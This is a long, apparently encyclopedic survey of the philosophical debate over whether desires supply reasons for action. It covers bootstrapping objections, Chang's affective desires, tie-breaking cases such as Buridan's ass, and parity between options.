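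Darwall makes a similar claim about desires. When a one-year-old refuses to eat a healthy food such as broccoli, her parents needn't treat her refusal as a reason to stop trying. Once she is an adult, her not wanting it is a reason for them to leave her alone. Dancy allows that someone's desires can give reasons to other people, who should respect her autonomy, but he thinks this has little to do with her own reasons. Darwall replies that she should respect herself too, and that if she gave in and ate the broccoli, she might be failing to treat herself as her parents' equal.

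If Darwall is right, Dancy's claim that a desire never adds to a person's reasons is false as it stands. But Darwall says that these desires get their weight from the person's dignity, and he doesn't regard this as a concession to the desire-based view. In the terms of the earlier distinction, the desire looks more like a condition of the reason than its ground. The ground would be respect for the person, and what respect requires depends on what she wants. A value-based theorist could accept this and add "deciding for herself" to the reasons for the daughter's choice.

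### Where the chain of desires begins

A desire-based theorist who traces Anna's reasons back to more basic desires will eventually reach one that is based on no further reason, such as a desire to enjoy her food. Dancy and Parfit argue that such a desire could not give her any reason to act. Shemmer (2013) reconstructs their argument in three steps in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*.

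1. A desire cannot give someone a reason to keep that desire.
2. A desire that gives no reason to keep it gives no reason to satisfy it either.
3. So no desire gives anyone a reason to satisfy it.

Shemmer defends step 2. Suppose that Anna wants to see a film, that this desire is her only reason to see it, and that she has no reason to keep the desire or to lose it. She could then rationally wish the desire away, if wishing could remove it. But her reason to see the film would disappear too, and Shemmer thinks that, other things being equal, nobody can rationally wish away a reason they are aware of. So if the desire gives her a reason to see the film, it must also give her a reason to keep the desire.

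This principle seems too strong for reasons in general. A dog owner has a reason to buy dog food, but she may have no reason to keep the dog if a neighbour would look after it equally well. She can give the dog to the neighbour without being irrational, even though she then loses her reason to buy the food. Shemmer could reply that owning the dog is only a condition of her reason, which comes from the dog's needs, and that the principle applies only to the sources of reasons. Shemmer would still need to explain why sources and conditions should differ in this way.

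Shemmer rejects step 1, for which Dancy gives no argument. Darwall also thinks a desire-based theorist can reject it, because giving up a desire works against satisfying it. If Anna stops wanting to see the film, she is less likely to see it, so while she wants to see it, she has some reason not to stop. Shemmer makes the same point about Schroeder's Ronnie, for whom the dancing at the party is a reason both to go and to keep liking to dance.

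Unlike Dancy, Parfit argues for step 1. If desires could give people reasons to keep them, someone who wanted to be in pain in the future, and fully understood what it would be like, would have a reason to go on wanting it. Parfit thinks this is clearly false. Shemmer replies that on the most plausible desire-based view, only desires that a person endorses supply reasons. To endorse a desire is to have a policy of treating it as a reason, where that policy doesn't conflict with the person's other policies. Most people have a policy of ignoring passing desires that would hurt them later, so a desire for future pain would give them no reason. Shemmer thinks this is why Parfit's intuition is so common and why it proves little. But the reply doesn't cover the rare person who does endorse the desire, and Shemmer accepts that such a person could have a reason to keep it.

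Another worry is that if desires justify keeping themselves, people would have reason to acquire countless new ones. Shemmer answers that a reason to keep a desire one already has is not a reason to acquire it. Similarly, a new member of a community who has full voting rights can vote to keep her membership, but she could not vote on her own admission.

### Can a desire create its own authority?

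Even with that distinction, the idea that a desire can justify itself faces what philosophers call the bootstrapping objection. Richard Holton raises this objection about intentions. If intending to do something gave people a reason to do it, they could create reasons simply by forming intentions. The corresponding objection about desires is that merely wanting something cannot justify pursuing it.

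Ventham (2025), in *You Only Get Out What You Put In*, defends the desire-based view against two versions of the objection. One is that desires would produce contradictory demands. Philippa wants to become a great philosopher, so she ought to get out of bed and work. But she also wants to stay in bed because the morning is cold, so it seems that she ought not to get up. Ventham replies that these are two different "oughts", each relative to a desire or set of desires, and that they contradict each other no more than the desires do. Both can hold at once, just as gravity keeps pulling a person down while she walks across a room. What Philippa ought to do overall depends on all her desires.

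The other version is that desires are the wrong kind of thing to produce an "ought", since they can be foolish, weak-willed or immoral. Ventham replies that an "ought" has no more authority than the desire it comes from. Philippa places little value on her wish to stay in bed, so the "ought" it produces is weak.

Ventham's argument does not rely on Proportionalism, the view that stronger desires make for stronger reasons, although Ventham finds that view persuasive. One could hold instead that every reason requires a desire, but that its weight depends on something else, such as whether the desire is moral.

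The reply works against critics who think the desire-based view gives foolish desires too much authority. It is less effective against Dancy, who thinks a desire has no authority apart from the reasons behind it. He can say that Philippa's ambition outweighs her wish to stay in bed because philosophy is more worth doing than lying in the warm. Ventham's positive argument is that desires explain why an "ought" applies to a particular person. If Em no longer wants hot coffee, Em no longer has a reason to warm the jug. But that would also be true if the desire were only a condition of the reason. And if a moral standard independent of desires fixes how much a reason weighs, part of the reason's authority comes from outside the desire, as Ventham acknowledges by calling this version a hybrid.

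### What Anna takes to be a reason

The claim that people desire things for reasons is about what they *take* to be reasons. Tanyi calls these "conceived reasons" and notes that they may not be real ones. Suppose the chef left last week, so the food now has a weight of only 1, but Anna hasn't heard and wants to go as much as ever. She thinks her reasons total 7, but they total 3. Her desire to go can therefore pass on at most 3 to the phone call, or nothing if the restaurant has closed.

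Gregory uses this distinction to try to settle whether what people ought to do depends on their desires. If desires are beliefs about reasons, what it is *rational* for Anna to do depends on her desires, because it depends on what she believes. But what she has reason to do doesn't depend on them, because her beliefs may be false. So it is rational for her to set out for the restaurant, even though she has better reason to go elsewhere.

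This is unlikely to satisfy defenders of the desire-based view. Williams's man who mistakes petrol for gin may be rational in pouring himself a drink. But Williams was making a claim about the reasons people really have, and on Gregory's account that claim is still false.

The possibility of mistakes also makes it hard to explain how people know what reasons they have. McCormack (2022), in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good*, describes a passenger on a long flight whose legs ache. She feels an intense desire to stretch them into the aisle, and she seems to know without deliberating that the relief is a reason to do it. The desire-based view explains this simply by saying that her desire makes it true that she has a reason. But then a basic desire could never be wrong. If she had a baffling desire to drink a can of paint, she would have some reason to drink it.

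Mistakes are easy to explain if a desire instead presents its object as good, because it may present something as good when it isn't. But then it may seem that a desire can only make it *likely* that there is a reason. McCormack compares this to coming home and seeing your spouse's car in the drive. If your spouse drives to work only three days in five, the car makes it likely that they are home, but not certain. The passenger seems to be in a better position than someone who sees the car.

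McCormack's solution is to distinguish two kinds of desire. Some are an awareness of something's value and guarantee that there is a reason, while others are only illusions of value and carry no such guarantee. Both come from the same capacity for recognising value, which sometimes fails. Its fallibility doesn't reduce every desire to weak evidence, just as someone who occasionally misreads a clock can still know the time when she reads it correctly.

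It is less clear that people can tell which kind of desire they have. McCormack says they can in favourable circumstances, by reflecting. But if Anna's desire was an awareness of value until the chef left and an illusion afterwards, she would not have noticed the change.

McCormack holds that reasons come from value and that desires reveal them. On this view, wanting something can settle whether there is a reason to pursue it, but does not create that reason. In the passenger's case, the value is relief from an ache, and Sobel would say that relief is good only because the passenger dislikes the ache. McCormack allows that the value of pleasure might depend on some part of her psychology other than the desire. Her desire to stretch would still only make her aware of a reason, but that reason might itself come from her dislike of the ache.

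## Are there desires that rest on no reasons?

If desires only pass on reasons, anyone who wants something must see some reason to want it, and any impulse that lacks such a reason must be a mere urge. Chang thinks that many ordinary desires fit neither description. Sometimes, walking down the pavement, she wants to turn a cartwheel. The idea just appeals to her, and she doesn't think that anything counts in favour of doing it. She calls such felt attractions affective desires. A person can have one without believing, or even being inclined to believe, that there is a reason to pursue its object.

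### Chang's examples

In some of Chang's examples, people could be thinking about reasons, but nothing suggests that they are. In restaurants she sometimes feels like eating something of a certain colour, so she might order the spinach fricassee because its greenness appeals to her. Students in her classes sometimes fall for each other, and everyone in the room can see it. The attraction already explains what Chang and the students do. It explains nothing more to add that she must be inclined to see greenness as a reason to order spinach, or that the students must be inclined to think they have reasons to be together.

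A defender of the value-based view could still say that people have the extra thought without noticing it. Chang therefore also describes people who seem unable to have it.

- The taste of a piece of chocolate cake appeals to a diabetic. He knows from experience that he dislikes chocolate, and he has just tested his blood sugar and knows that one bite would put him in a coma and kill him.
- A teenager wants to skip school, but her strict upbringing has left her incapable of thinking that she has any reason to.
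- A small child wants mashed carrots but doesn't yet have the concept of a reason.

The diabetic's case is a stronger objection to Gregory than to Scanlon. Gregory holds that a desire is a belief about reasons, but the diabetic doesn't believe he has a reason to eat the cake. Scanlon requires only that something *seem* to be a reason, and the taste of the cake might seem like one to the diabetic even though he knows better. Chang replies that we can describe the case that way but don't have to, because it also makes sense to suppose that the cake merely attracts him. The child, like the baby that Copp and Sobel mention, is harder for Scanlon to explain.

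Chang also explains why the opposite view is tempting. Many people are what she calls "rationalizers", who start to see reasons for having something once it attracts them. For example, someone who likes the idea of going to China may start thinking about the food and the sights because she already wants to go. Thoughts about reasons would then often be an effect of the desire rather than part of it.

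### Why these are not urges

Chang distinguishes the desire to turn a cartwheel from an urge, such as the impulse of Quinn's man with the radios. If the desire were an urge, the example would be easy to dismiss, since nobody in this debate thinks that urges rest on reasons. Urges and affective desires both involve a feeling, but only an affective desire is an attitude towards something. A person with an affective desire to turn a cartwheel finds the act appealing, while a person with an urge feels a push to move and has no attitude to the act itself. An affective desire may come on suddenly, but so may a belief, and people don't conclude that sudden beliefs justify nothing.

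By Chang's test, a state counts as a desire if it makes sense to ask for a reason for it, even if the answer is "none". Wanting to turn a cartwheel also passes this test, so a desire can rest on no reason and still be the kind of state that could have rested on one.

Copp and Sobel reach a similar view of desire. They imagine a woman who takes a short cut through a rose garden and stops to smell a rose. She would say she just felt like it. Scanlon could argue that since she noticed the rose and felt drawn to it, she must have taken there to be a reason to smell it. Copp and Sobel think this over-intellectualises the attraction by treating it as a kind of judgment. A desire also doesn't have to keep directing a person's attention to reasons. Someone can want to go home at the end of the day without repeatedly thinking of the pleasures of being there.

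Chang reports that Scanlon, in his reply to Copp and Sobel, admitted that his claim about all ordinary desires might have been "overly broad", but maintained that it holds for ordinary desires in general. The concession matters because the argument against the desire-based view concludes that *no* desire supplies a reason. If only most desires rest on apparent reasons, the rest might supply reasons of their own, as the hybrid view says.

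### Tanyi's three replies

Tanyi accepts that Chang's examples threaten the claim that people desire things for reasons, and considers three ways to save it.

One response is to deny that people who act on affective desires act fully intentionally. Raz and others hold that to act intentionally is to act for something one takes to be a reason. If they are right, someone who turns a cartwheel without seeing any reason to isn't acting intentionally, and her desire is an urge after all. Chang's supporters will reject this view, so Tanyi looks for signs of reduced intentionality that both sides would accept. The most promising is a loss of control. Someone who kicks a door in anger has less control than usual over whether she kicks it. A kleptomaniac may steal with great skill but have no control over whether she steals.

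Chang's examples need not involve any such loss. The woman on the pavement can decide against the cartwheel, and even a smoker who wants to quit can resist the cigarette he craves. Turning a cartwheel also takes coordination, so it is not like tugging one's ear absent-mindedly while talking. One difficulty remains. On a common theory, an intentional action requires a belief that the action will bring about what the person wants, but here the action *is* what she wants. Tanyi answers with Alfred Mele's view that the desire itself can contain a plan for turning a cartwheel, which guides the action as such a belief would. Tanyi concludes that the actions are intentional and that this way of saving the claim fails.

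Another possibility is that people with affective desires respond to reasons without thinking of them as reasons. Raz points out that people pull away from something painful without any such thought. Nomy Arpaly describes people who slowly change their minds as evidence builds up, without ever thinking of it as evidence. Perhaps the greenness of the green dish is likewise a small reason to order it, and the person who does so is responding to that reason. The diabetic's response to the cake may then be an error in a generally reliable ability to respond to reasons.

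Tanyi thinks this explanation needs a way to tell a response to a reason from a mere reaction, and cannot find one. One test is whether the person would name the reason afterwards, but Chang's characters might not. Biology might explain why people respond to pain as a reason, but it is less likely to explain why anyone would respond that way to the colour of spinach fricassee. Pointing to the facts that set off the desire doesn't help either. A kleptomaniac also responds to facts, such as that the jewel is shiny and would be easy to take, and nobody in this debate wants to say that her desire therefore rests on reasons. If an observer has to decide which facts count, they will miss reasons that make sense only to the person with the desire.

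Tanyi prefers to say that the attraction itself includes something like a thought about reasons, following Jennifer Hawkins's *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good* (2008). Hawkins starts from research showing that infants look surprised when objects behave in unfamiliar ways, so they seem sensitive to the fact that objects have definite shapes and move along continuous paths. They don't yet have the concept of a physical object, but they have a simpler capacity that serves some of the same functions. Hawkins suggests something similar about desire. Before children have the concepts of goodness or of a reason, certain responses to things *feel* fitting to them. Adults acquire the concepts but keep the feelings, which can conflict with what they judge to be worth doing.

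On this account, turning a cartwheel feels to Chang as if it makes sense, although she doesn't judge that she has a reason to do it. The diabetic judges that nothing favours eating the cake, but eating it still feels fitting. The account also covers the child with the carrots, since Hawkins developed it partly to explain how children can have desires without having evaluative concepts. Tanyi sees it as an advantage that the account explains these desires by the same feeling that made them seem like counterexamples.

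Tanyi admits that there was no evidence from developmental psychology that feelings of attraction have this content, and Hawkins presents the account as a hypothesis. Chang's explanation is simpler because it needs only the attraction. Tanyi replies that a theory can be a serious competitor before there is evidence for it. That is fair, but it shows only that affective desires no longer clearly refute the claim, not that the claim is true.

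The account also weakens the claim. Anna's desire could pass on what she took to be reasons, the good food and the short walk, but a vague feeling that a cartwheel makes sense leaves a desire with nothing specific to pass on. If the feeling is correct, something must count in favour of the cartwheel, and a value-based theorist has to say what it is. The most likely answer is that it would be fun, which brings back the dispute over whether things are enjoyable only because people want or like them. If the feeling is mistaken, Chang has no reason to turn the cartwheel, and the same will be true of a great many harmless whims.

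### From having the desire to having a reason

If Chang is right that her desire to turn a cartwheel rests on no reason, then treating the desire as a reason doesn't count an earlier reason twice. But that doesn't show that the desire gives her a reason. Someone could agree that the cartwheel appeals to her and still hold that she has no reason to turn one.

Chang's main argument that affective desires supply reasons relies on cases where people feel like taking one of two equally good options. She also uses her terror of cockroaches, which she considers harmless, to show how a desire and a value could each support an action. Nothing about a cockroach makes running from it worthwhile, but running is also a way to allay her fear, and under that description there may be a reason to do it. A value-based theorist will reply that fear is unpleasant and that the reason is the relief. The cartwheel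 example avoids this reply because wanting to turn a cartwheel need not be unpleasant.

Smithies and Weiss argue more directly that the feeling supplies the reason. They focus on basic desires, which aren't based on beliefs or other desires. On their view, a basic desire is a disposition to feel attraction or aversion at the thought of doing something. A person can find out whether she wants to eat tomatoes by imagining eating them and noticing how she feels. This fits their requirement that people be able to discover their reasons by reflecting. They also distinguish attraction from pleasure. Someone might be attracted to the idea of tasting durian, a pungent tropical fruit, but hate the flavour. Being attracted to another person can also be miserable.

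Shaw (2020), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, points out that "supplying a reason" can mean several things. A belief that the room is on fire makes it rational to run even if, as with Parfit's hotel guest, there is no fire and nothing favours running. Being in pain, by contrast, is itself a reason to take a painkiller. What Smithies and Weiss call a "subjective reason" can be like the belief about the fire, so an attraction could make it rational to turn a cartwheel without counting in favour of doing so. The attraction would support the desire-based or hybrid view only if it were more like pain, and so itself a reason to act.

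### Whether the feeling does the work

Shaw doubts that the feeling is enough even to make an action rational. If a device in someone's brain interfered with her desires and gave her an attraction to acquiring saucers of mud that felt just like any other attraction, Shaw thinks it would do nothing to make acquiring mud rational. Shaw says the same about a professor who feels a strong aversion, out of racial hatred, to students of a particular skin colour. Addiction is a more common example. Richard Holton and Kent Berridge argue that addictive drugs disrupt the dopamine system so that the desire for them becomes increasingly disconnected from any pleasure the user expects.

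If two attractions feel the same but only one makes acting on it rational, the feeling alone is not enough to make the action rational. Shaw notes that pain doesn't vary in this way, since a pain from a damaged nervous system is as good a reason to take a painkiller as any other pain.

Smithies and Weiss can reply to the mud case. They are asking what is rational given what a person knows, and the woman may know nothing about the device. If her attraction feels exactly like an ordinary one, it is hard to see how its hidden cause could change what it makes sense for her to do. If she does know about the device, they can say that this knowledge cancels any reason the attraction gave her. The professor's case is harder for them, because he may know full well what he feels and why. They would have to say either that something else he knows cancels the reason, or that his aversion gives him a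 slight reason that other considerations far outweigh. Many people will find the second answer hard to accept.

Shaw looks instead to what attraction is for, drawing on Peter Railton's account of desire. Someone sees another person enjoying a cold beer and wants one too. Her attraction motivates her to buy a beer and leads her to expect to like it. If the beer disappoints her, she will be less keen next time. When this system works normally, it steers people towards things such as warmth, sweet food and company, which have tended to help humans survive and reproduce. Shaw suggests this is why people are entitled to act on their attractions without first checking whether there is a reason to. The brain device and the addictive drug disrupt this system, so the entitlement no longer holds.

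In the companion paper *Desire and what it's rational to do*, Shaw describes basic desires as attuning people to their reasons. On this view, which a value-based theorist could accept, a desire is more like evidence of a reason than the ground of one. Someone may therefore be entitled to act on a whim even when nothing in fact favours doing so, just as she may be entitled to trust her eyes when they mislead her.

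### Is desiring something like seeing that it is good?

Several philosophers hold that a desire represents an action as good in some respect, much as perception represents the world as being a certain way. McCormack (2023) calls this view "perceptualism" and counts Hawkins, as well as Smithies and Weiss, among its supporters. Perception seems a better model than belief because people can have conflicting desires without being irrational. Someone can want the cake and also want to refuse it, just as a stick in water can look bent and feel straight.

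Archer argues in *Do Desires Provide Reasons?* that even if desires do represent things as good, they don't supply reasons in the way that perceptions do. Suppose you are in a windowless room and use a counting rhyme to decide whether it is rainy, overcast or sunny outside. The rhyme lands on "overcast". That may be correct, but the rhyme gives you no reason to believe it, whereas seeing the clouds would. A belief based on the rhyme instead of the sight of the clouds would therefore not be rational.

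Suppose you are sitting under a tree and a small broken branch is about to fall within reach. You have no reason to catch it and no reason not to. It would be rational to catch it because you want to. Archer says that if you didn't care either way, it would be just as rational to toss a coin and catch the branch because the coin came up heads. A coin toss can therefore take the place of the desire, whereas only something that supplies reasons can take the place of a perception.

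Someone might object that tossing a coin makes sense only if you already want to do one thing or the other, and that this more general desire justifies the choice. Archer replies that if you can see through a thin curtain that it is either raining or snowing, but not which, a rhyme that lands on "snowing" doesn't entitle you to believe it is snowing. So if a desire to do one thing or the other could justify choosing one of them, desires would still differ from perceptions. But reasons for action often justify choices this way. A patient who needs either of two equally good medicines has a good enough reason to take the one the coin picks.

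Archer notes that the argument does not apply to Chang, who thinks that a desire supplies a reason through how it feels and not by representing anything as good. The argument is also less damaging to perceptualism than it first appears. Although it is irrational to believe something without evidence, it is not irrational to do something harmless for no reason. Catching the branch would therefore be rational whether or not wanting to catch it supplied a slight reason, so the example cannot show which is true. It would be a better test if catching the branch did you some slight harm, such as grazing your hand. Catching it because of a coin toss would then be rather silly, but catching it because you really wanted to might not be. If so, a value-based theorist would have to explain the difference by something other than the desire, such as the fun of making the catch.

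## Can a desire settle a choice when the other reasons are balanced?

Two options are tied when there are good reasons for each and, on balance, those reasons favour neither. This differs from having no reasons either way, as may happen when a branch falls within reach and someone could catch it or not. If someone facing a tie wants one option more, and wanting supplies even a slight reason, the desire should settle the choice. Two leading critics of desire-based reasons come close to accepting that it does.

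Raz (1999), in *Incommensurability and agency*, imagines someone who can have a pear or a banana. She has reason to eat one of them, and it doesn't matter which. Raz says that if she wants the banana but takes the pear, she acts irrationally. In this case her want functions as a reason, though a "very peculiar" one. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond Rationalism*, explains that Raz thinks people normally have several options supported by reasons, none more strongly than the others. If so, ties would be common, and wants may often function as reasons in this way.

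Scanlon says he often walks to his office by one of two routes just because he feels like it. The attraction may be a sign that he will enjoy that route more, but he grants that he may simply go with whatever appeals at the time. In that case, he isn't sure whether he acts for a reason. If he does, he says, such cases are "special, rather trivial".

Chang thinks these concessions undermine the value-based view. Raz holds that to want something is partly to believe there is a reason to have it. But the person choosing fruit believes this of the pear as much as of the banana, so the belief can't explain why it would be irrational to take the pear. Chang suggests that the felt attraction to the banana explains it. She also adapts the story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. In her version the ass feels like eating the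 left bale, but not because of its position or any other feature. Chang thinks the ass now has most reason to go left.

### Wanting one option and wanting both

Tanyi distinguishes two kinds of tie. In the first, the person wants only one of the options. For example, a talented pianist is bored with the piano and wants to become a philosopher. Even if the reasons for the two careers are equally strong, it seems he should choose philosophy, because that is what he wants.

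A value-based theorist can answer that his desire is only a condition of his having a reason. A life of philosophy is worthwhile, but perhaps that gives him a reason to pursue it only if it appeals to him. Since playing the piano doesn't appeal to him, the merits of a concert career give him no reason to pursue one, and his reasons were never balanced. Scanlon says something similar about his own career. The answer is plausible for careers but less so for choices of fruit, since someone who needs potassium has a reason to eat a banana whether or not she wants one.

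In the second kind of tie, the pianist wants both careers but wants philosophy more. Both sets of reasons now meet the condition, so the value-based theorist can't say that one set has lapsed.

Tanyi offers two explanations of how the pianist could want philosophy more without thinking it better. Perhaps, as Chang would say, he has a felt attraction to philosophy in addition to the desires that rest on his reasons. Or perhaps he has only reason-based desires, and one of them is stronger than its reasons warrant. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing, which reasons guide, from picking, which people do when they have no preference among the options, as when a shopper takes one of many identical tins of soup. The pianist isn't picking, because on either explanation he prefers philosophy.

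### Other explanations of the ass's choice

A value-based theorist could say that feeling like eating the left bale is evidence that the ass would enjoy it more. Chang replies that the bales are identical, so any extra enjoyment could come only from the feeling itself. That reply is compatible with Heathwood's point that a desire can be part of an enjoyment without being the source of the reason. Chang's other reply is better. She thinks the ass would still have a reason to go left even if it would enjoy both bales equally and would not be disappointed to end up with the right-hand one.

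Perhaps the ass goes left for no reason. Chang contrasts the ass with people who absent-mindedly drum their fingers on a keyboard or hum at a red light. The ass attends to both bales and is aware of being drawn to one. But a shopper can also pay full attention while picking a tin of soup, so attention doesn't show that there is a reason. Chang's stronger argument is that we would be puzzled if the ass went right, and would look for a reason to go right that offset the reason to go left.

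Shaw agrees that going right would be puzzling but gives a different explanation. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that the match is off if it is raining, but doesn't conclude that the match is off. We would wonder whether she was tired or distracted. Yet the reason to think the match is off is the rain, not her belief that it is raining. Her failure to draw the conclusion is puzzling because it suggests that her mind isn't working normally. Attractions normally move people to act, so an unexplained failure to act on one may be puzzling for the same reason.

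Shaw argues that it would be odd for the ass to go right, but not foolish, because foolish choices are usually those made for no good reason or against the balance of reasons, and the ass has good reasons to eat the right bale. This seems correct. If a friend said she fancied the banana and then took the pear, we might be surprised, but we would hardly criticise her. Chang's explanation may still be true, but the puzzle doesn't establish it.

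A third possibility is that the desire works like a coin toss, which could replace it in Archer's example of the branch. The coin landing heads is not in itself a reason to go left. It matters only to someone who has decided to go by the coin. Chang accepts that desires sometimes work like this, but not that they always do. When she chooses between an Italian and a Chinese meal, what she feels like eating seems relevant from the start, not only once everything else has turned out equal. Her opponents can reply that the relevant consideration is how much she would enjoy each meal. Chang would then have to suppose, as she does with the bales, that she would enjoy both equally.

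### Reasons to follow an inclination

Tanyi thinks the comparison with a coin is incomplete until someone explains why people may let their desires decide in some cases and not in others. Tanyi prefers an explanation that appeals to higher-order reasons, which are reasons for using one way of deciding rather than another. Suppose Scanlon compares his two routes and finds that the reasons for each are balanced. He also values spontaneity, which gives him a reason to let small decisions depend on his mood. His desire then settles which way he walks, but only because the value of spontaneity permits it to.

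Chang objects that people's inclinations also matter in larger decisions, such as choosing a career, a partner or a place to live. Tanyi answers that other higher-order reasons apply there, such as self-realisation. Efficiency is another higher-order reason, since following an inclination saves further deliberation. But tossing a coin would save as much effort, so efficiency doesn't explain why it would be odd to take the less appealing option. Spontaneity and self-realisation explain this better, because following an inclination serves them better than tossing a coin would.

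Tanyi also argues that Chang herself needs higher-order reasons. Chang says that what someone feels like doing is irrelevant when the choice is between saving one drowning stranger and saving two. According to Tanyi, something must determine when a desire is relevant, and Chang's paper offers no alternative to higher-order reasons. But Chang points out that values are not always relevant either. Beauty can be a reason to choose something, but not to choose one candidate over another for a philosophy job. Nobody concludes from this that beauty is a reason only when some further reason permits us to consider it. So the fact that desires are sometimes irrelevant doesn't show that they have no force of their own.

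Tanyi acknowledges that the appeal to higher-order reasons faces a regress. Suppose Scanlon values both spontaneity and keeping to a routine, and these reasons are balanced too. If he feels like being spontaneous, that desire seems to break the tie. A value-based theorist could appeal to a still higher-order reason, but Chang could imagine a tie there as well.

Tanyi answers that a tie between two routes doesn't imply a tie between the reasons for deciding one way or another, so the regress arises only in some cases, perhaps very few. On this account, higher-order reasons explain most tie-breaking desires, and the hybrid view applies only to the rest.

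If the claim that people desire things for reasons is meant as an account of what a desire is, a single desire that rests on no reason refutes it. But Tanyi doubts that this would rescue the desire-based view, which would have to trace every reason back to desires of that kind, and there may not be enough of them.

### From ties to ordinary choices

Chang thinks that affective desires supply reasons in many cases besides ties. Her argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of attraction. A *feature-bound* attraction is to some feature of a thing, such as the creaminess of a banana. A *feature-free* attraction is to the thing as such. For example, when a magician asks someone to choose a card, they may feel drawn to one even though the cards all look alike from the back.

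1. At a tie, a feature-free attraction to something supplies a reason to have it.
2. To be attracted to a feature is to be attracted to that feature as such.
3. So an attraction to a feature supplies a reason to have the feature, and therefore to have the thing that has it.

If this is right, many ordinary attractions supply reasons. Chang adds that these reasons can outweigh others. Someone might have more value-based reason to become a doctor, but her attraction to philosophy could give her more reason overall to become a philosopher.

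Suppose the value-based reasons for medicine have a weight of 10, those for philosophy have a weight of 9, and her attraction to philosophy has a weight of 2. If the weight of her attraction is added to the other reasons, philosophy wins by 11 to 10. But if a desire can only break ties, medicine wins by 10 to 9. The table compares the two rules as the value of philosophy varies.

| Value of medicine | Value of philosophy | If the attraction adds 2 | If the attraction only breaks ties |
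|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Philosophy, 12 to 10 | Philosophy |
| 10 | 9 | Philosophy, 11 to 10 | Medicine |
| 10 | 7 | Medicine, 10 to 9 | Medicine |

The rules disagree only in the middle row. One argument for Chang's rule is that it would be strange for an attraction to decide the matter when the careers are level but count for nothing if medicine becomes very slightly better. Yet tie-breakers often work this way. In many football leagues, goal difference separates teams that are level on points, but no number of goals makes up for a missing point. So a desire could settle a tie without being able to outweigh any other reason.

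Chang therefore needs cases like the middle row, in which an attraction justifies choosing something slightly worse. Her career example is meant to be one. But people usually enjoy and persevere with work that attracts them, and a value-based theorist would already have counted these benefits in the 9. Once we set those benefits aside, it is less obvious that someone should give up the better career because the other one appeals to her. It is easier to believe that she may skip a slightly better Italian meal because she feels like Chinese food.

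Tanyi has a different objection. If higher-order reasons explain why feature-free attractions matter at ties, those attractions have little force of their own to extend to other cases. But this objection is only as strong as that explanation. The second step of Chang's argument is harder to fault, because if being drawn to a bale for no particular feature supplies a reason, being drawn to the greenness of a dish seems to supply one too.

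### Equal, incomparable or on a par

Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that balanced reasons often aren't equally strong, although the numbers make it look as though they must be. She supports this with the small-improvement argument. Suppose you taste some lemon sorbet and some apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. You then add whipped cream to the pie, which makes it tastier. If the sorbet and the plain pie had been equally tasty, the pie with cream would now have to taste better than the sorbet. But you may find that it doesn't. In that case the sorbet and the plain pie were not equally tasty, although neither was better. Ignorance probably doesn't explain this result, since few people know better than you how something tastes to you.

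One explanation is that the two desserts are *incomparable*, meaning there is no truth about how they compare in taste. *Hard Choices* argues instead that they are *on a par*, meaning they differ in how good they taste, but the difference doesn't favour either. For example, two essays might both deserve a B, one for its originality and the other for its thoroughness, without being exactly equally good. *Parity and Comparability* challenges the part of Chang's case meant to rule out incomparability.

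According to *Hard Choices*, it makes sense to toss a coin between equally good options, but not between careers that are on a par. If the options are incomparable, reason can't guide the choice, and one can only pick one arbitrarily.

Whether a desire can settle a choice depends on how the other reasons are balanced. Between identical bales, any reason to prefer one would settle the matter. But if two careers are on a par, a slight reason in favour of one may, like the whipped cream, improve it without making it better than the other. An attraction might therefore settle the ass's choice but not the pianist's. The weights of 10 and 9 also assume a common unit for comparing careers, and *Hard Choices* doubts that there is one.

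In *Hard Choices*, Chang also argues that Raz's treatment of the fruit is unstable. If wanting the pear is relevant to which fruit to choose, we should have counted it before declaring the fruits incomparable, and using it afterwards counts it twice. If it wasn't relevant, making it relevant changes the question. This is consistent with her earlier claim about the bales, where only the *other* reasons are balanced and the desire is one more reason. But it does mean a desire can't break a tie that remains after we have counted it.

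Chang appeals to the will to settle those ties. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, she calls the reasons we don't create "given" reasons, including any that come from desires. When given reasons don't settle a choice, a person can create a new reason by committing herself to something about one of the options. Someone torn between philosophy and the circus might commit herself to the thrill of the trapeze, and so come to have most reason to join the circus. Most people choosing dinner can just pick without committing to anything, but a chef whose identity is tied to food might need to commit. Wanting one option more is different from committing to it, since people often find that they want something without having done anything to cause the desire.

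### Whether all reasons can come from outside the agent

The hybrid view still faces the objection that it gives justification two unrelated sources. If some reasons come from what a person wants and others from what is valuable, some justification seems to come from inside the agent and some from outside. Chang argues in the 2004 paper that all justification could come from outside.

Chang argues that one action can be described in two ways, and that running from the cockroach has something in its favour only as a way of allaying her fear. Similarly, if two people run from a scorpion and only one is afraid, both have a reason to avoid a painful sting, but the frightened one has the extra reason that running would allay the fear. This is a fact about the action, even though the fear is in the person. In that sense, Chang says, the reason lies outside the agent, just as the danger of the sting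 does.

This answers the objection, but only by using "outside" very broadly. A desire-based theorist could say the same about every reason. For instance, it is a fact about going to the party that it would help Ronnie get the dancing he wants. Chang accepts that desires can supply reasons even if all justification comes from outside the agent. So the argument shows that the hybrid view can have a single source of justification, but it doesn't show that the view is true. In her later work on the will, Chang gives up the single source, because a reason that someone creates by committing herself to something comes from the commitment.

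## Do desires for pointless or terrible things supply reasons?

Anyone who holds that desires supply reasons for action has to say whether every desire does. The examples so far have mostly involved desires for harmless things, such as an ice cream, a dance or a career in philosophy. But David Hume, who inspired the desire-based view, held that someone could prefer the end of the whole world to a scratch on the finger without going against reason. Parfit thinks desire-based and value-based theorists disagree most deeply about reasons for having desires, rather than reasons for acting. A value-based theorist can say that some things are not worth wanting, while a desire-based theorist has to count a basic desire for something pointless or terrible like any other, or find a way to exclude it.

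### Pointless desires

John Rawls imagines a clever man who earns his living by solving mathematical problems and whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Shemmer cites Rawls as someone who sees nothing irrational in a life planned around this hobby. A value-based theorist can agree, since the man enjoys counting. The case would be harder if he took no pleasure in it and just wanted to have counted the grass.

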